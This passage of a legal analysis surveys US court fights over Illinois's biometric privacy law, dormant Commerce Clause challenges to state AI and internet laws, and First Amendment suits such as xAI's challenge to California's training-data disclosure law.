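The courts had to decide who counts as aggrieved. In 2014 a 14-year-old named Alexander Rosenbach went on a school trip to a Six Flags amusement park, where staff scanned his thumb for the season pass his mother had bought online. Nobody gave him or his mother any paperwork. She sued on his behalf, and the company argued that he had suffered no harm. An appeals court agreed that a "technical violation" was not enough to make someone aggrieved.

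The Illinois Supreme Court's *Rosenbach v. Six Flags Entertainment Corp.* (2019) reversed that decision unanimously. The justices pointed out that when Illinois legislators want to require proof of actual damage, they say so in the statute, as they did in the state's consumer fraud law. They also reasoned that because a person can replace a stolen Social Security number but not a fingerprint, legislators wanted to prevent misuse before it happened, and private lawsuits were the only means of enforcement they had provided. The justices thought compliance "should not be difficult."

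Lawsuits then surged, many of them from workers who clocked in with a fingerprint. In 2022, in the first case to reach a jury, truck drivers won $228 million from BNSF Railway. The judge set the amount aside because the Act lets courts decide whether to award damages, and the two sides settled for $75 million.

### Damages for every scan

The next dispute was over how to count violations. Latrina Cothron managed a White Castle restaurant, where employees scanned their fingerprints to see their pay stubs and use the computers. She alleged that the company did not ask for her consent until 2018, ten years after the Act took effect. White Castle argued that her claim arose only with the first scan after the Act took effect, so she had sued too late. Cothron answered that each scan was a new violation.

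In *Cothron v. White Castle System, Inc.* (2023), four of the seven Illinois Supreme Court justices agreed with Cothron that each scan of her fingerprint without consent gave rise to a separate claim under the state's Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA). The system had to capture her fingerprint every time to compare it with the stored copy, and the Act forbids capturing a fingerprint without consent. This is a natural reading of the text, but it produced absurd sums. An employee who scanned a finger once a day, 250 days a year for five years, would have 1,250 claims, worth $1.25 million at the lower rate of $1,000 each. White Castle estimated its exposure at up to $17 billion (Jaworski and Herman, *Each Scan an Accrual*). The majority noted that judges could award less and asked the legislature to "make clear its intent regarding the assessment of damages" (Nixon Peabody, *Certain BIPA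 claims accrue with each collection*, 2023).

Legislators responded 18 months later, and since August 2024 repeated scans of the same person by the same method have counted as one violation. They did not specify whether the change applied to lawsuits already under way, and several trial judges decided that it did not. The Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Illinois and two neighboring states, overruled them in April 2026. It reasoned that the amendment changed only the remedy, not the companies' duties, according to Sidley's *Seventh Circuit Limits Potential Damages Under BIPA, Holds 2024 Amendment Applies Retroactively* (2026). Illinois's own courts have final authority over Illinois law and could still disagree.

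Legislators corrected a result that the judges themselves had thought excessive. But for more than three years, companies had to negotiate settlements without knowing whether they owed a worker $1,000 or $1 million.

### The federal limit on suits without harm

*Rosenbach* governs who can sue in Illinois courts. Federal courts require standing, and *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021) made it harder to show in privacy cases. TransUnion, a credit bureau, had put alerts on people's files when their names matched names on a government list of suspected terrorists and drug traffickers, without checking anything else. Sergio Ramirez learned of his alert when a car dealer refused to sell him a car. He sued on behalf of 8,185 people under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which lets consumers recover damages set by statute.

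In TransUnion v. Ramirez (2021), the Supreme Court held 5–4 that only 1,853 of the 8,185 class members had standing. Congress can create a right to sue, but a federal court will hear the case only if the violation caused a concrete harm. TransUnion had sent misleading reports about the 1,853 to businesses, which the majority considered similar to defamation. The other 6,332 had misleading alerts in their files that nobody outside the company had seen during the period at issue. The majority compared these alerts to an insulting letter that its author leaves in a desk drawer. Justice Thomas, who dissented with the three liberal justices, noted that such cases could now go to state courts instead.

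The requirement that plaintiffs in federal court show a concrete harm can work against companies. A 2005 federal law lets defendants move most large class actions from state to federal court, where judges are often more skeptical of such suits. But if the company then shows that nobody suffered a concrete harm, the case goes back to state court, where plaintiffs need not show one under *Rosenbach*. In *Thornley v. Clearview AI* (2021), the plaintiffs deliberately claimed no injury beyond the violation itself, and the Seventh Circuit sent the case back to state court, as they wanted. The same court has accepted that taking someone's fingerprint without consent is a concrete harm, so Cothron could sue in federal court.

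*TransUnion* matters more for rights only to receive information. Suppose a state lets job applicants sue employers that do not tell them about AI screening. An applicant who got the job anyway would probably not have standing in federal court, so the claim would depend on how state judges read the law.

### Facebook and Clearview

The largest payment in a private suit under the Illinois Act came from Facebook, which had scanned users' photos to suggest whom to tag. Illinois users sued in 2015. The Ninth Circuit held that creating a template of someone's face without consent was a concrete harm, and Facebook agreed to pay $550 million. The trial judge, James Donato, questioned whether that was enough, and Facebook raised the amount to $650 million. About 1.6 million people received roughly $400 each.

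Facebook also agreed to turn face recognition off for the affected users unless they opted in, and to delete the templates of those who did not. In November 2021, nine months after Donato approved the deal, the company stopped using the system worldwide and said it would delete the templates of more than a billion people. It cited public concern and unclear regulation. The lawsuit probably contributed, but it is hard to tell how much.

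Texas has had a biometric law since 2009, but only its attorney general can enforce it, and none sued under it until 2022, after the Illinois users had won their settlement. Meta, Facebook's parent company, paid Texas $1.4 billion in 2024 over the same feature, twice what the Illinois suit obtained. The money went to the state, not to the people whose faces the company had scanned.

The clearest change to a product followed a lawsuit against Clearview AI, which copied billions of photos from public websites and sold a tool that identifies strangers from a picture. The American Civil Liberties Union sued the company in an Illinois court. In a 2022 settlement, Clearview agreed to stop selling access to its database to most private companies and individuals anywhere in the country. It also agreed not to sell to any public body in Illinois, including the police, for five years. One state's statute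 thus restricted sales nationwide, although Clearview could still sell to police in other states and to federal agencies.

A separate nationwide class action got much less. Clearview could not afford a large payment, partly because the lawsuits had dried up its funding, according to Biometric Update's *US biometric data privacy lawsuit against Clearview concludes after 5 years*. The lawyers instead negotiated a claim to 23 percent of Clearview's value if it went public or someone bought it. The trial judge valued the claim at over $50 million. The people whose photos Clearview had taken would therefore gain if its business grew. A bipartisan group of states called the deal unfair because it did not stop Clearview from using these people's faces (Bloomberg Law's *Clearview AI Biometric Deal Faces Renewed Pushback From States* (2025)).

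In July the Seventh Circuit (2026) threw out the approval of the settlement because residents of a few states would receive far more than everyone else. The judges saw no inherent problem with the stake in the company or the lack of an injunction. Maatman, Ryan and Zmick (2026) explain in *Seventh Circuit Undoes Novel Privacy Class Settlement* that the nationwide group and the state groups needed separate representatives in the negotiations. The case is open again, six years after Clearview became widely known.

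### Money and consent forms more often than new designs

Most cases under the Illinois Act have ended more like White Castle's, with a cash settlement, than like the ACLU's, which limited whom Clearview could sell to. White Castle paid about $9.4 million, or roughly $1,000 per worker, and the Act allowed it to keep scanning fingerprints once it had consent. Because the Act requires notice and a signature, a company can usually comply with a form. Plaintiffs' lawyers also have a reason to prefer cash, because courts often set their fees as a share of it. The ACLU was not seeking damages for a class, so it could hold out for limits on Clearview's sales.

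The Act has also affected what companies offer in Illinois. Sony did not sell its robot dog Aibo there because the dog recognizes faces. In 2018 Google excluded Illinois and Texas from a popular feature that matched users' selfies with paintings. Residents of these states kept control of their facial data but could not use products available to other Americans. People in most other states had neither this protection nor a right to sue.

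Suits continue over newer uses of AI, and the Seventh Circuit has upheld certification of a class of people who used an Amazon feature that shows shoppers how products would look on their faces (Law360's *Class Certification Affirmed In BIPA Suit Over Amazon's Virtual Try-On Feature* (2025)). But few legislatures have copied the private right to sue that made the Illinois law powerful. IAPP's *SECURE Data Act* notes that the federal bill's drafters defend its lack of private lawsuits by pointing out that the general privacy laws most states have adopted do not allow them either. If Congress passed the bill as written, its preemption clause would probably displace much of the Illinois law.

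## When a state law burdens interstate commerce too much

AI companies fear that one state's law will determine how they build products for the whole country. They can challenge such a law under the dormant Commerce Clause, even though Congress has passed no general AI statute. The Constitution gives Congress power over commerce among the states, and the Supreme Court has long inferred that states may not obstruct that commerce, even where Congress has not acted. The text doesn't state this rule, and Justice Thomas, among others, has criticized the inference. Congress can permit a state law that judges have blocked or override one they have upheld.

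### Protectionist laws and neutral laws

Courts almost always strike down state laws that discriminate against businesses in other states. In a16z's *The Dormant Commerce Clause Explained*, the lawyer Paul Mezzina said that basically all the justices agree on this rule. His example was New Jersey's ban on out-of-state garbage in its landfills, which the Supreme Court struck down in 1978. A state can save such a law only by proving that it serves a legitimate purpose that no neutral law would achieve. Maine did this in 1986 for its ban on importing live baitfish, because inspectors had no good way to check the fish for parasites. Courts would probably strike down an AI law that exempted local developers or required companies to hire local auditors.

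Most state AI laws apply equally to local and outside companies, so judges would use the more lenient test from *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970). Arizona had ordered a company to pack its Arizona cantaloupes inside the state before shipping them. The company already packed them at its plant 31 miles away in California, and a new plant in Arizona would have cost about $200,000. Arizona wanted the boxes to show where the fruit came from, to help its growers' reputation. The justices ruled for the company and held that a neutral law fails only if its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive in relation to the putative local benefits." "Putative" means claimed, so the state doesn't have to prove the exact value of those benefits.

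### The pork case

The leading modern decision is the U.S. Supreme Court's *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California's Proposition 12, which about 63 percent of voters approved in 2018, bans the sale of pork from breeding pigs kept in spaces too small to turn around in, or from their offspring. Two farm groups sued. They conceded that the law treated California farmers the same as everyone else, but estimated that compliance would raise farmers' production costs by 9.2 percent. Since California imports almost all its pork, companies in other states would bear most of the increase. The trial judge dismissed the case before hearing any evidence, so the justices assumed these estimates were true and considered only whether they could amount to a violation.

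The farm groups also made a more ambitious argument, that a state law is almost automatically invalid if its practical effect is to control commerce outside the state. They relied on three older cases about the prices of milk, liquor and beer. Justice Neil Gorsuch answered that in each of those cases a state had used price rules to take away outside sellers' advantages, so the cases were about discrimination. He added that many ordinary state laws affect behavior elsewhere. A state's income tax can make people move, and its environmental rules can determine where a company builds a factory. The Court was unanimous on this part, as *The Relevance of Ross to Geolocation and the Dormant Commerce Clause* notes.

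The argument that states can't regulate conduct outside their borders survives in a narrower form. In 2025 the Eighth Circuit ruled against a Minnesota law that controlled the prices drug makers charged wholesalers, because those sales took place outside Minnesota. The court held that such a law can be invalid even if it doesn't discriminate against anyone. The American Innovators Network (2025), which lobbies for AI startups, cites the ruling in a memo on state AI laws, but acknowledges that the law is less clear for statutes that regulate out-of-state conduct without setting prices.

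The farm groups also argued that Proposition 12 failed the *Pike* test, and here the justices split four ways.

| Justices | Could judges weigh this law's costs against its benefits? | Did the complaint show a substantial burden on commerce? | Outcome they favored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gorsuch, Thomas | No | No | Dismiss |
| Barrett | No | Yes | Dismiss |
| Sotomayor, Kagan | Yes | No | Dismiss |
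| Roberts, Alito, Kavanaugh, Jackson | Yes | Yes | Send back to the lower court |

Six justices thought judges could weigh the law's burden on commerce against its benefits, and five thought the burden was substantial, but only four thought both, so the farm groups lost. Gorsuch argued that no court can compare money with moral concern for animals, and that voters and legislators should make that choice. No majority joined him on this, so lower courts still apply *Pike*. An AI company could take some hope from the five votes on the burden, although those justices disagreed about whether judges could do the weighing.

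### *Pataki* and the internet

Before *Ross*, companies that wanted to keep states from regulating the internet often cited *American Libraries Ass'n v. Pataki* (1997). New York had made it a crime to use a computer to send a child sexually explicit material that is harmful to minors. Libraries, booksellers and online groups sued, and Loretta Preska, a federal trial judge in Manhattan, blocked the law for three reasons. Website owners could not keep New Yorkers out, so the law in effect governed websites in every state. Its burden on commerce clearly exceeded its benefit, partly because New York could hardly prosecute people abroad. The internet, like the railroads, needed a single set of national rules. New York did not appeal, according to the Media Coalition, a free-speech group.

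Federal appeals courts used similar reasoning against laws in New Mexico, Vermont and Virginia between 1999 and 2004. But Washington's highest court upheld a state ban on deceptive spam in 2001 because a sender could comply everywhere by telling the truth. Goldsmith and Sykes (2001) warned in *The Internet and the Dormant Commerce Clause* that Preska's argument threatened nearly every state regulation of internet communications. Gorsuch quoted their article in *Ross* when he listed ordinary state laws with effects outside the state.

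The factual basis for *Pataki* has also weakened. According to a post on The Volokh Conspiracy, a law blog, the early rulings tended to assume website operators could not control where their content went. Websites can now usually estimate a visitor's location from their internet address. In *South Dakota v. Wayfair* (2018), the Supreme Court let states require online sellers with no local premises to collect sales tax, partly because software could help sellers handle different states' rules. *Wayfair* was about taxes, but the post argues that its reasoning extends to other state laws.

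A ruling in Utah shows that location can still matter. In 2026 the state amended its age-verification law for pornography websites so that a site could be liable even if a user in Utah had disguised their location with a virtual private network (VPN). Pornhub's owner, Aylo, sued, and on September 24 Judge David Barlow issued a preliminary injunction against that provision. He wrote that it "essentially imposes strict liability" on websites for locating their users, meaning that a site is liable even if it took every reasonable precaution (KSL's *Judge temporarily blocks Utah's new age verification law in Pornhub lawsuit*). Silverstein (2026), in *Federal Court Blocks Utah’s “Actual-Location” Age-Verification Provision*, explains that no technology can locate every user with certainty, so a site could be safe only by checking the ages of people far beyond Utah. Barlow found that this burden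 probably violated the dormant Commerce Clause.

He left the rest of Utah's age-verification law in force, so the ruling does not bring back *Pataki*'s idea that states cannot regulate the internet. It suggests that a state should accept a company's reasonable efforts to identify the state's residents. An AI law that punished a developer whenever a resident got around the developer's location checks would have the same defect.

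### Weighing one AI law

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 is a useful law to test because it targets the largest developers. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and report serious safety incidents to the state. The law covers them wherever they train their models.

The California law does not discriminate against other states, and it sets no prices. Several of the largest developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have their headquarters in California, so local companies bear much of the cost. A judge would therefore apply *Pike*, and would need to find a substantial burden on interstate commerce before weighing it against the law's local benefits. The table below uses invented amounts to show how the calculation would work if the judge found such a burden.

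| Item | Hypothetical figure | What a judge would know |
|---|---|---|
| Extra yearly cost per developer | $3 million | Companies have records, but would do some of this work anyway |
| Developers covered | 10 | Roughly known |
| Total yearly cost | $30 million | Depends on the cost per developer |
| Harm to Californians from one catastrophe | $10 billion | Unknown, and it depends on the kind of disaster |
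| Reduction in the yearly chance of a catastrophe | 0.1 percentage points | Unknown |
| Yearly benefit to Californians | $10 million | Depends on the two unknown figures above |

On these figures the cost is three times the benefit, and a judge might call the burden excessive. If the law reduced the yearly chance of a catastrophe by 1 percentage point, the benefit would be $100 million, more than three times the cost. The cost and benefit would be equal at 0.3 points. The case would therefore depend on a number that nobody can measure, since no AI catastrophe of this kind has happened and there is no record of how often such laws prevent one.

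The cost figure is also less certain than it looks. Under *Pike*, courts weigh the burden on interstate commerce, which is not the same as a company's total compliance cost. Large developers published safety plans before California required them to, and New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties, so a judge would have to separate out the part of the cost that California's law causes. The test also doesn't define "clearly excessive," so even a judge with perfect information would have to decide whether a burden three times the benefit is enough to strike down a law.

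The state would probably win, because the challenger has to show that the burden is excessive and judges usually accept a plausible safety benefit without requiring the state to quantify it. Some judges would follow Gorsuch and refuse to compare lives with compliance costs.

### The patchwork argument

Companies have a better argument against laws that affect the model itself. A developer offers one model in every state because it cannot afford to train fifty versions, so if one large state demands changes to how the model works, people everywhere get the changed version. The strictest state then sets the national rule, although voters elsewhere had no say in it. The R Street Institute's *Congress Should Lead on AI Policy, Not the States* argues that this makes AI different from pork, since a key factor in *Ross* was that producers had many ways to adapt their operations. The venture capital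 firm a16z, which invests in AI companies, argues in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* that the doctrine is "far from dormant" despite *Ross*.

The argument is strongest where two states make contradictory demands. Illinois once required trucks to use curved mudguards when Arkansas required straight ones, so a truck could not legally use the same mudguards in both states. The Supreme Court struck down the Illinois rule in *Bibb v. Navajo Freight Lines* (1959). An AI developer could be in a similar position if one state required it to correct a model's unequal results for different groups and another banned the correction. But *Bibb* is one of a group of decisions about trucks and trains that Gorsuch treated as separate in *Ross*. A developer would have to persuade a judge that an AI model is more like interstate transport than like the pork sales at issue in *Ross*.

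The pork producers had already stressed the one-product argument. Hord (2025), testifying to Congress for the industry, complained that farmers must raise the whole hog to California's standard even though the law covers only some of the meat. He warned of a "regulatory patchwork" and asked Congress to step in. The industry turned to Congress because it had lost in court. Sellers of many products handle different state standards by making separate versions, meeting the strictest standard everywhere, or leaving a state. Gorsuch wrote that companies selling in several states must normally follow the laws of each.

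AI companies can also tailor their products to individual states more easily than farmers can. A chatbot can show a notice to users in one state, refuse certain requests there, or switch off a feature without retraining the model. Google and Sony withheld products from Illinois over its biometric law, and Pornhub blocked visitors from Utah. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog criticizes Trump's executive order on AI for relying on "increasingly outdated assumptions about technological uniformity."

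This reply works well for rules about notices and outputs, but less well for rules about training, which a developer cannot apply to one state's users alone. A developer could withdraw from a small state, but few could afford to leave California. After *Ross*, though, a heavy cost does not automatically make a law unconstitutional. Disclosure laws are the least vulnerable, since a developer can often publish one document that satisfies several states. A law dictating how companies train models used entirely elsewhere would be much more vulnerable, and so would two laws that no developer could obey at once. Companies that object only to the variety of state rules will probably have to persuade Congress to act.

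### No ruling yet on an AI law

No court appears to have decided whether a state AI law violates the dormant Commerce Clause. xAI argued that Colorado's AI Act did, but the state replaced the act before a judge could consider the claim. WLF's June survey nonetheless counted the case as the AI Litigation Task Force's first win. xAI's suit against Minnesota relies only on free speech, according to AI Challenge Watch.

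The closest pending cases concern websites. In July 2026 a federal judge in Maryland let NetChoice, a trade group for technology companies, add a commerce claim to its challenge to the state's online child safety law. NetChoice argues that the law could force websites either to collect data on where users live or to apply Maryland's rules outside the state. The judge did not decide whether NetChoice was right (MLex's *NetChoice can add commerce clause claim in Maryland Kids Code challenge* (2026)). The Utah case may not produce a higher court ruling soon either. By October 12 a judge had put it on hold because legislators might amend the law (Winslow (2026), in *Pornhub's lawsuit against Utah is on hold*).

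If the Justice Department sued in its own name, claiming that a state law burdens interstate commerce too much, a judge might refuse to hear the case. A series of posts on Notice & Comment, the *Yale Journal on Regulation*'s blog, argues that judges should refuse to hear many such suits because the suits would increase the president's power at the expense of Congress. A company that must comply with the state law would not have this problem, so the first ruling will more likely come from a private suit.

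## Free speech challenges to AI laws

AI companies have taken free speech arguments further in court than arguments about interstate commerce. The First Amendment protects companies as well as people, and it limits a state's power both to restrict speech and to compel it. Many AI laws do one or the other, for example by banning certain images or by making developers publish a summary of their training data. The result usually depends on which test the judge applies, since a law that fails one test may pass another.

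### How a court chooses its test

A judge first asks whether the law regulates speech. A ban on discriminatory hiring regulates conduct, even when an employer discriminates by putting up a sign. If the law does regulate speech, the judge then asks whether it depends on what the speaker says. In *Reed v. Town of Gilbert* (2015), an Arizona town let political signs be larger and stay up longer than signs pointing the way to a church service. The Supreme Court considered the town's rules content-based because an official had to read a sign to know which rule applied. Content-based laws normally face strict scrutiny, and few survive it. Judges usually treat laws that require someone to say something specific as content-based too.

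Commercial speech, such as advertising, gets less protection than most other speech. Courts judge restrictions on it under the test from *Central Hudson* (1980), a case about a New York ban on advertisements promoting electricity use. They apply a more lenient test, from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), to required disclosures. In that case, an Ohio lawyer had advertised that injured women would owe no legal fees if they lost, without mentioning that they might owe court costs. The Supreme Court let Ohio require that information, reasoning that a business has little constitutional interest in withholding plain facts about its own service.

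| Test | When judges use it | What the state must show | Usual result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | The law targets a subject or viewpoint, or forces someone to speak on one | The law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest | The law falls |
| Intermediate scrutiny, including *Central Hudson* | The law ignores content, or restricts commercial speech | The law advances a substantial interest without restricting much more speech than necessary | Either side may win |
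| *Zauderer* | The law requires factual, uncontroversial disclosures about a product or service | The disclosure is reasonably related to a substantial interest and not unduly burdensome | The law stands |

Judges disagree about when *Zauderer* applies. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court refused to apply it to notices about state-funded abortions that California required in pregnancy clinics, because abortion was not an "uncontroversial" topic. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) traces later decisions by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states. In 2019 the court upheld a city's rule requiring shops to warn customers about carrying phones in their pockets. It later rejected cancer warnings for two chemicals because scientists disagreed about the risk. In 2024 it blocked a law that required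 social media companies to report how they handled hate speech and misinformation, and another that required websites to assess the risks they posed to children.

Sokhansanj and Arnold, who work at LawAI, suggest that judges seem more comfortable with disclosures that explain how a product works than with those that make a company call its own product harmful. This informal distinction fits most of these cases, but the phone warning survived even though it suggested a danger.

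### Whether a ranking system or a model's output is speech

The leading case on algorithms is *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024). Texas had barred the largest social media platforms from removing or demoting posts because of their viewpoint, and Florida had passed a similar law. NetChoice challenged both before they took effect. The Supreme Court sent both cases back because the lower courts had looked mainly at the best-known feeds, such as Facebook's, and not at how the laws applied to other services, such as messaging. To have a whole law struck down on free speech grounds, a challenger must show that its unconstitutional applications substantially outweigh its constitutional ones.

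Justice Elena Kagan, writing for the majority, nonetheless gave the lower courts guidance. A platform that selects and orders other people's posts by its own standards is making an expressive choice, as a newspaper editor does, and a state may not interfere merely to achieve a better balance of views. She left open whether this also holds for a feed that responds only to users' behavior and applies no standards of the platform's own. In a concurrence, Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether a human being has made an expressive choice when a platform's owners tell an AI tool to remove "hateful" posts and leave the tool to determine what counts as hateful.

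No appeals court seems to have decided whether a chatbot's answers are speech. To argue that they are, companies can cite *Zhang v. Baidu* (2014), in which a New York federal judge held that the First Amendment protected a search engine's choice of results. They can also argue that users have a right to receive information, whoever or whatever wrote it. The main objection is that nobody at the company chose or even knew the particular words. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, hearing a suit over a teenager's death, declined to hold at that early stage that a chatbot's output is speech.

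Much in these free speech challenges depends on how closely a developer controls its model, and both sides have made claims about this that opponents could use against them in other disputes. The state attorneys general told the FTC that developers shape their models from the start, and xAI could cite this to show that Grok's answers are the company's own expression. But a company that calls a chatbot's answers its own speech will find it harder to deny responsibility when those answers injure someone.

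### California's training-data law

The most advanced speech case about AI concerns a disclosure law, California's Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013), rather than AI output. The law requires anyone who offers a generative AI system to Californians to post a "high-level summary" of the data used to develop it. It took effect on January 1, 2026, and covers systems released since 2022. The summary must address twelve topics, which The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) lists from the court's order. They include the datasets' sources or owners, the approximate number of data points, whether the datasets contain copyrighted material or personal information, and whether the developer used synthetic (artificially generated) data.

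The law exempts systems used only for security, flying aircraft, or national defense. It has no exemption for small companies and sets no penalty of its own. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) identifies the state's general unfair competition law as the likely means of enforcement.

xAI sued Attorney General Rob Bonta on December 29, 2025, and the next day posted a short summary that it said revealed no trade secrets. It made three claims:

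1. The law compels speech in violation of the First Amendment.
2. It destroys trade secrets without compensation, in violation of the Fifth Amendment's rule that the government must pay for private property it takes.
3. It is so vague that companies cannot know how much to disclose.

### Why the judge refused an injunction

On March 4, 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal denied xAI a preliminary injunction against California's AI training data disclosure law. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) says the order came on Thursday, which would be March 5, but MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026) had already summarized it late on March 4.

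Bernal first found that xAI had standing. According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026), he reasoned that the company had made only a partial disclosure and evidently did not want to disclose more, and that the state had not ruled out enforcing the law.

On speech, Bernal started from *Pharmaceutical Research & Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi* (2025), a Ninth Circuit case about drug prices. Under *Stolfi*, a duty to publish information directly to the public faces strict scrutiny unless the information counts as commercial speech. He decided that the summaries probably count as commercial speech because they help people choose among competing AI models. xAI argued that California's real aim was to expose bias in training data and so influence what models say. Bernal found no such aim in the statute. The language about bias that xAI quoted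 came from a labor federation that had supported the bill.

He then applied *Central Hudson*, the stricter of the two commercial speech tests. (PPC Land wrongly describes *Zauderer* as the stricter one.) He was inclined to think the summaries factual and uncontroversial, as *Zauderer* requires, but the Supreme Court has rarely used that test outside misleading advertising. He wrote that it "strains credulity" to suggest that no consumer could learn anything useful from the summaries. He did not yet have the evidence to decide whether California had asked for more than it needed. xAI had shown "a distinct possibility" of winning, which falls short of the likelihood that *Winter* requires.

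Bernal's choice of test is hard to reconcile with Ninth Circuit precedent. In the phone warning case, *CTIA v. City of Berkeley* (2019), the appeals court held that *Zauderer* also applies to disclosures that do not correct a deception. That ruling binds federal trial judges in California. If Bernal had followed it, the state would probably have won more clearly.

xAI's trade-secret claim failed for lack of detail. The company conceded that many developers' datasets overlap, and it never alleged that its own were unique, unusually large, or cleaned in a distinctive way. Bernal accepted that a dataset could in principle be a trade secret. The claim could become stronger if California demanded more than a general summary. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), the First Circuit struck down a Massachusetts law that would have let the state publish the ingredients of each cigarette brand, because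 it amounted to taking the companies' secret recipes. California's supporters often compare AB 2013 to an ingredient label, so they have to explain why a summary of sources reveals less than a recipe.

Bernal also rejected the vagueness claim for now, because a precise list of topics follows the phrase "high-level summary" and xAI had used the supposedly unclear word "dataset" throughout its own complaint.

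### The appeal

xAI appealed that month. The Ninth Circuit heard argument on November 18 and had not ruled by November 28, according to Popular AI. The trial court has paused its own proceedings, and developers must still comply with the law.

xAI wants strict scrutiny. In its view, commercial speech means speech that does no more than propose a transaction, and a summary of training data proposes nothing. It compares AB 2013 to the social media reporting law that the Ninth Circuit blocked in 2024. It also warns that even a partial account of its sources could tell rivals what data to collect.

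xAI may have a stronger argument in its narrower complaint, described in MLex's *California training data disclosure law unconstitutional, xAI tells US appeals court* (2026), that Bernal denied the injunction on speculation that California might someday justify the law. The Supreme Court held in *Ashcroft v. ACLU* (2004) that when the government must justify a speech restriction at trial, it must also justify it when a judge considers a preliminary injunction. If the record was too thin to show that AB 2013 demands no more than necessary, that gap arguably should have counted against the state. California's best reply is that the phone warning case entitles it to the easier *Zauderer* test, under which the gap would hardly matter.

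MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026) reports that California's lawyers call the summaries required by the law "classic commercial speech" and say xAI has not named one trade secret it would have to publish. Harrow and Rashkovich (2026), in *Brief of Amici Curiae Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology*, support California on behalf of a safety nonprofit and 28 scholars and groups. They argue that a company's reluctance to speak cannot decide the matter, since drug makers would also rather not list side effects. They add that developers write their own summaries and may include any explanation they like.

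Two of the twelve topics are harder to defend as plain fact. A developer must describe how its datasets serve the system's "intended purpose" and why it cleaned any of the data. Harrow and Rashkovich consider the reasons for cleaning data uncontroversial, which is usually true, but a developer that filters out racist or politically slanted text might have to explain a contested judgment. The judges could block these two requirements if they found them too close to opinion, and leave the other ten in place.

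The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University also took California's side. Its *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) summarizes its argument that judges should apply a relaxed standard to laws that help accurate information about commercial products circulate. The Institute asked the court to affirm Bernal's ruling on the First Amendment claim. Its support helps California because the law is harder to portray as censorship when free speech advocates defend it.

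MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026) describes a brief in which AI researchers argue that undisclosed training data can hide "benchmark contamination," where a model was trained on the questions in a test meant to measure its ability. Buyers would then overestimate the model. This is a good reason to require disclosure, but the summaries companies have posted may be too general to reveal the problem. OpenAI's summary groups its data into broad sources, such as public material and data from partners, and dates the start of collection to around 2018. xAI's is similarly broad. If such summaries satisfy the law, they probably do little harm to trade secrets and give consumers modest help.

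At the hearing, Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. The panel could avoid that question, and leave the choice of test for later, by holding only that Bernal acted reasonably on the evidence before him.

### From training data to safety plans

A broad ruling for xAI would threaten other transparency laws. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* names California's and New York's laws on frontier AI (the most capable models) and a similar Illinois measure. Chris MacKenzie of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation told Transformer that xAI's chance of winning was "probably pretty low" but that the damage could be great.

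No lawsuit against any of these frontier-safety laws seems to have been filed by July 2026. Sokhansanj and Arnold in June, and Transformer in July, discussed only the indirect threat from xAI's case. The largest developers may not have sued partly because they were already publishing safety plans and would gain little from a lawsuit.

Safety plans are more vulnerable to free speech challenges than training-data summaries, because a company can look up where its data came from but has to use judgment to describe how its model might cause a catastrophe. The closest comparison is a pair of California climate laws. One requires large companies to report their greenhouse gas emissions. The other, SB 261, requires them to publish a report on climate risks to their business and the steps they are taking to reduce them, according to Jones Day's *Ninth Circuit Enjoins SB 261's Climate-Related Risk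 Reporting Requirements* (2025). Frontier developers must publish a similar report about AI.

In November 2025 the Ninth Circuit suspended California's climate risk reporting law, SB 261, and left the state's emissions reporting law in force. FBT Gibbons' *Ninth Circuit Pauses SB 261 Climate Risk Reporting* interpreted this as a sign that the judges had more doubts about narrative reports than about measured quantities. On November 9, 2026, the court again blocked the risk reports. It let California require figures for emissions from a company's own operations and purchased energy, but blocked reports of indirect emissions, which come from suppliers and customers, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements*. Indirect emissions are also reported as numbers, though companies usually have to estimate them, so the court's distinction cannot simply be between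 figures and prose.

California has two arguments for treating AI safety plans differently from climate reports. First, a safety plan concerns a product that the company sells, while a climate report concerns risks to the company's finances. Second, the Ninth Circuit suggested in the 2024 social media case that a company's existing policies may be commercial speech even when its opinions on contested topics are not. The safety procedures a developer actually uses fit the description of existing policies fairly well, so a law requiring their publication would be harder to challenge than one requiring the developer to rate the likelihood of disaster.

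### Deepfake laws

Laws about AI-generated images and recordings have done worse in court when they concern politics. In 2024 Christopher Kohls, who publishes as "Mr. Reagan," posted a parody of a Kamala Harris campaign advertisement with an imitation of her voice. Governor Gavin Newsom responded that such manipulation "should be illegal," and that September he signed two laws on election deepfakes. One required large platforms to remove or label them. The other, AB 2839, let people sue users who posted or reposted them and required labels on satire (Spoto, 2025, *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge*).

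In August 2025, Judge John Mendez struck down two California laws on deceptive election content. He rejected the one regulating platforms because of Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal statute that generally protects websites from liability for what their users post. Section 230 is one of the few existing federal laws that clearly override state rules on AI content, though it probably doesn't cover what a company's own model writes. In *Kohls v. Bonta* (Mendez, 2025), he then ruled against the other law, AB 2839, without a trial, in favor of Kohls, the Babylon Bee (a satirical website) and another plaintiff. He had already blocked most of AB 2839 in 2024 under strict scrutiny, because it targeted speech about elections and less restrictive remedies existed, such as answering a false video with a true one or suing for defamation.

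A September 2026 order on Montana's election deepfake law protects only the plaintiffs. Injunctions are normally limited this way after *CASA*, but the limit works poorly in speech cases. A satirist who did not sue may delete a video rather than hire a lawyer, even if the law is probably unconstitutional.

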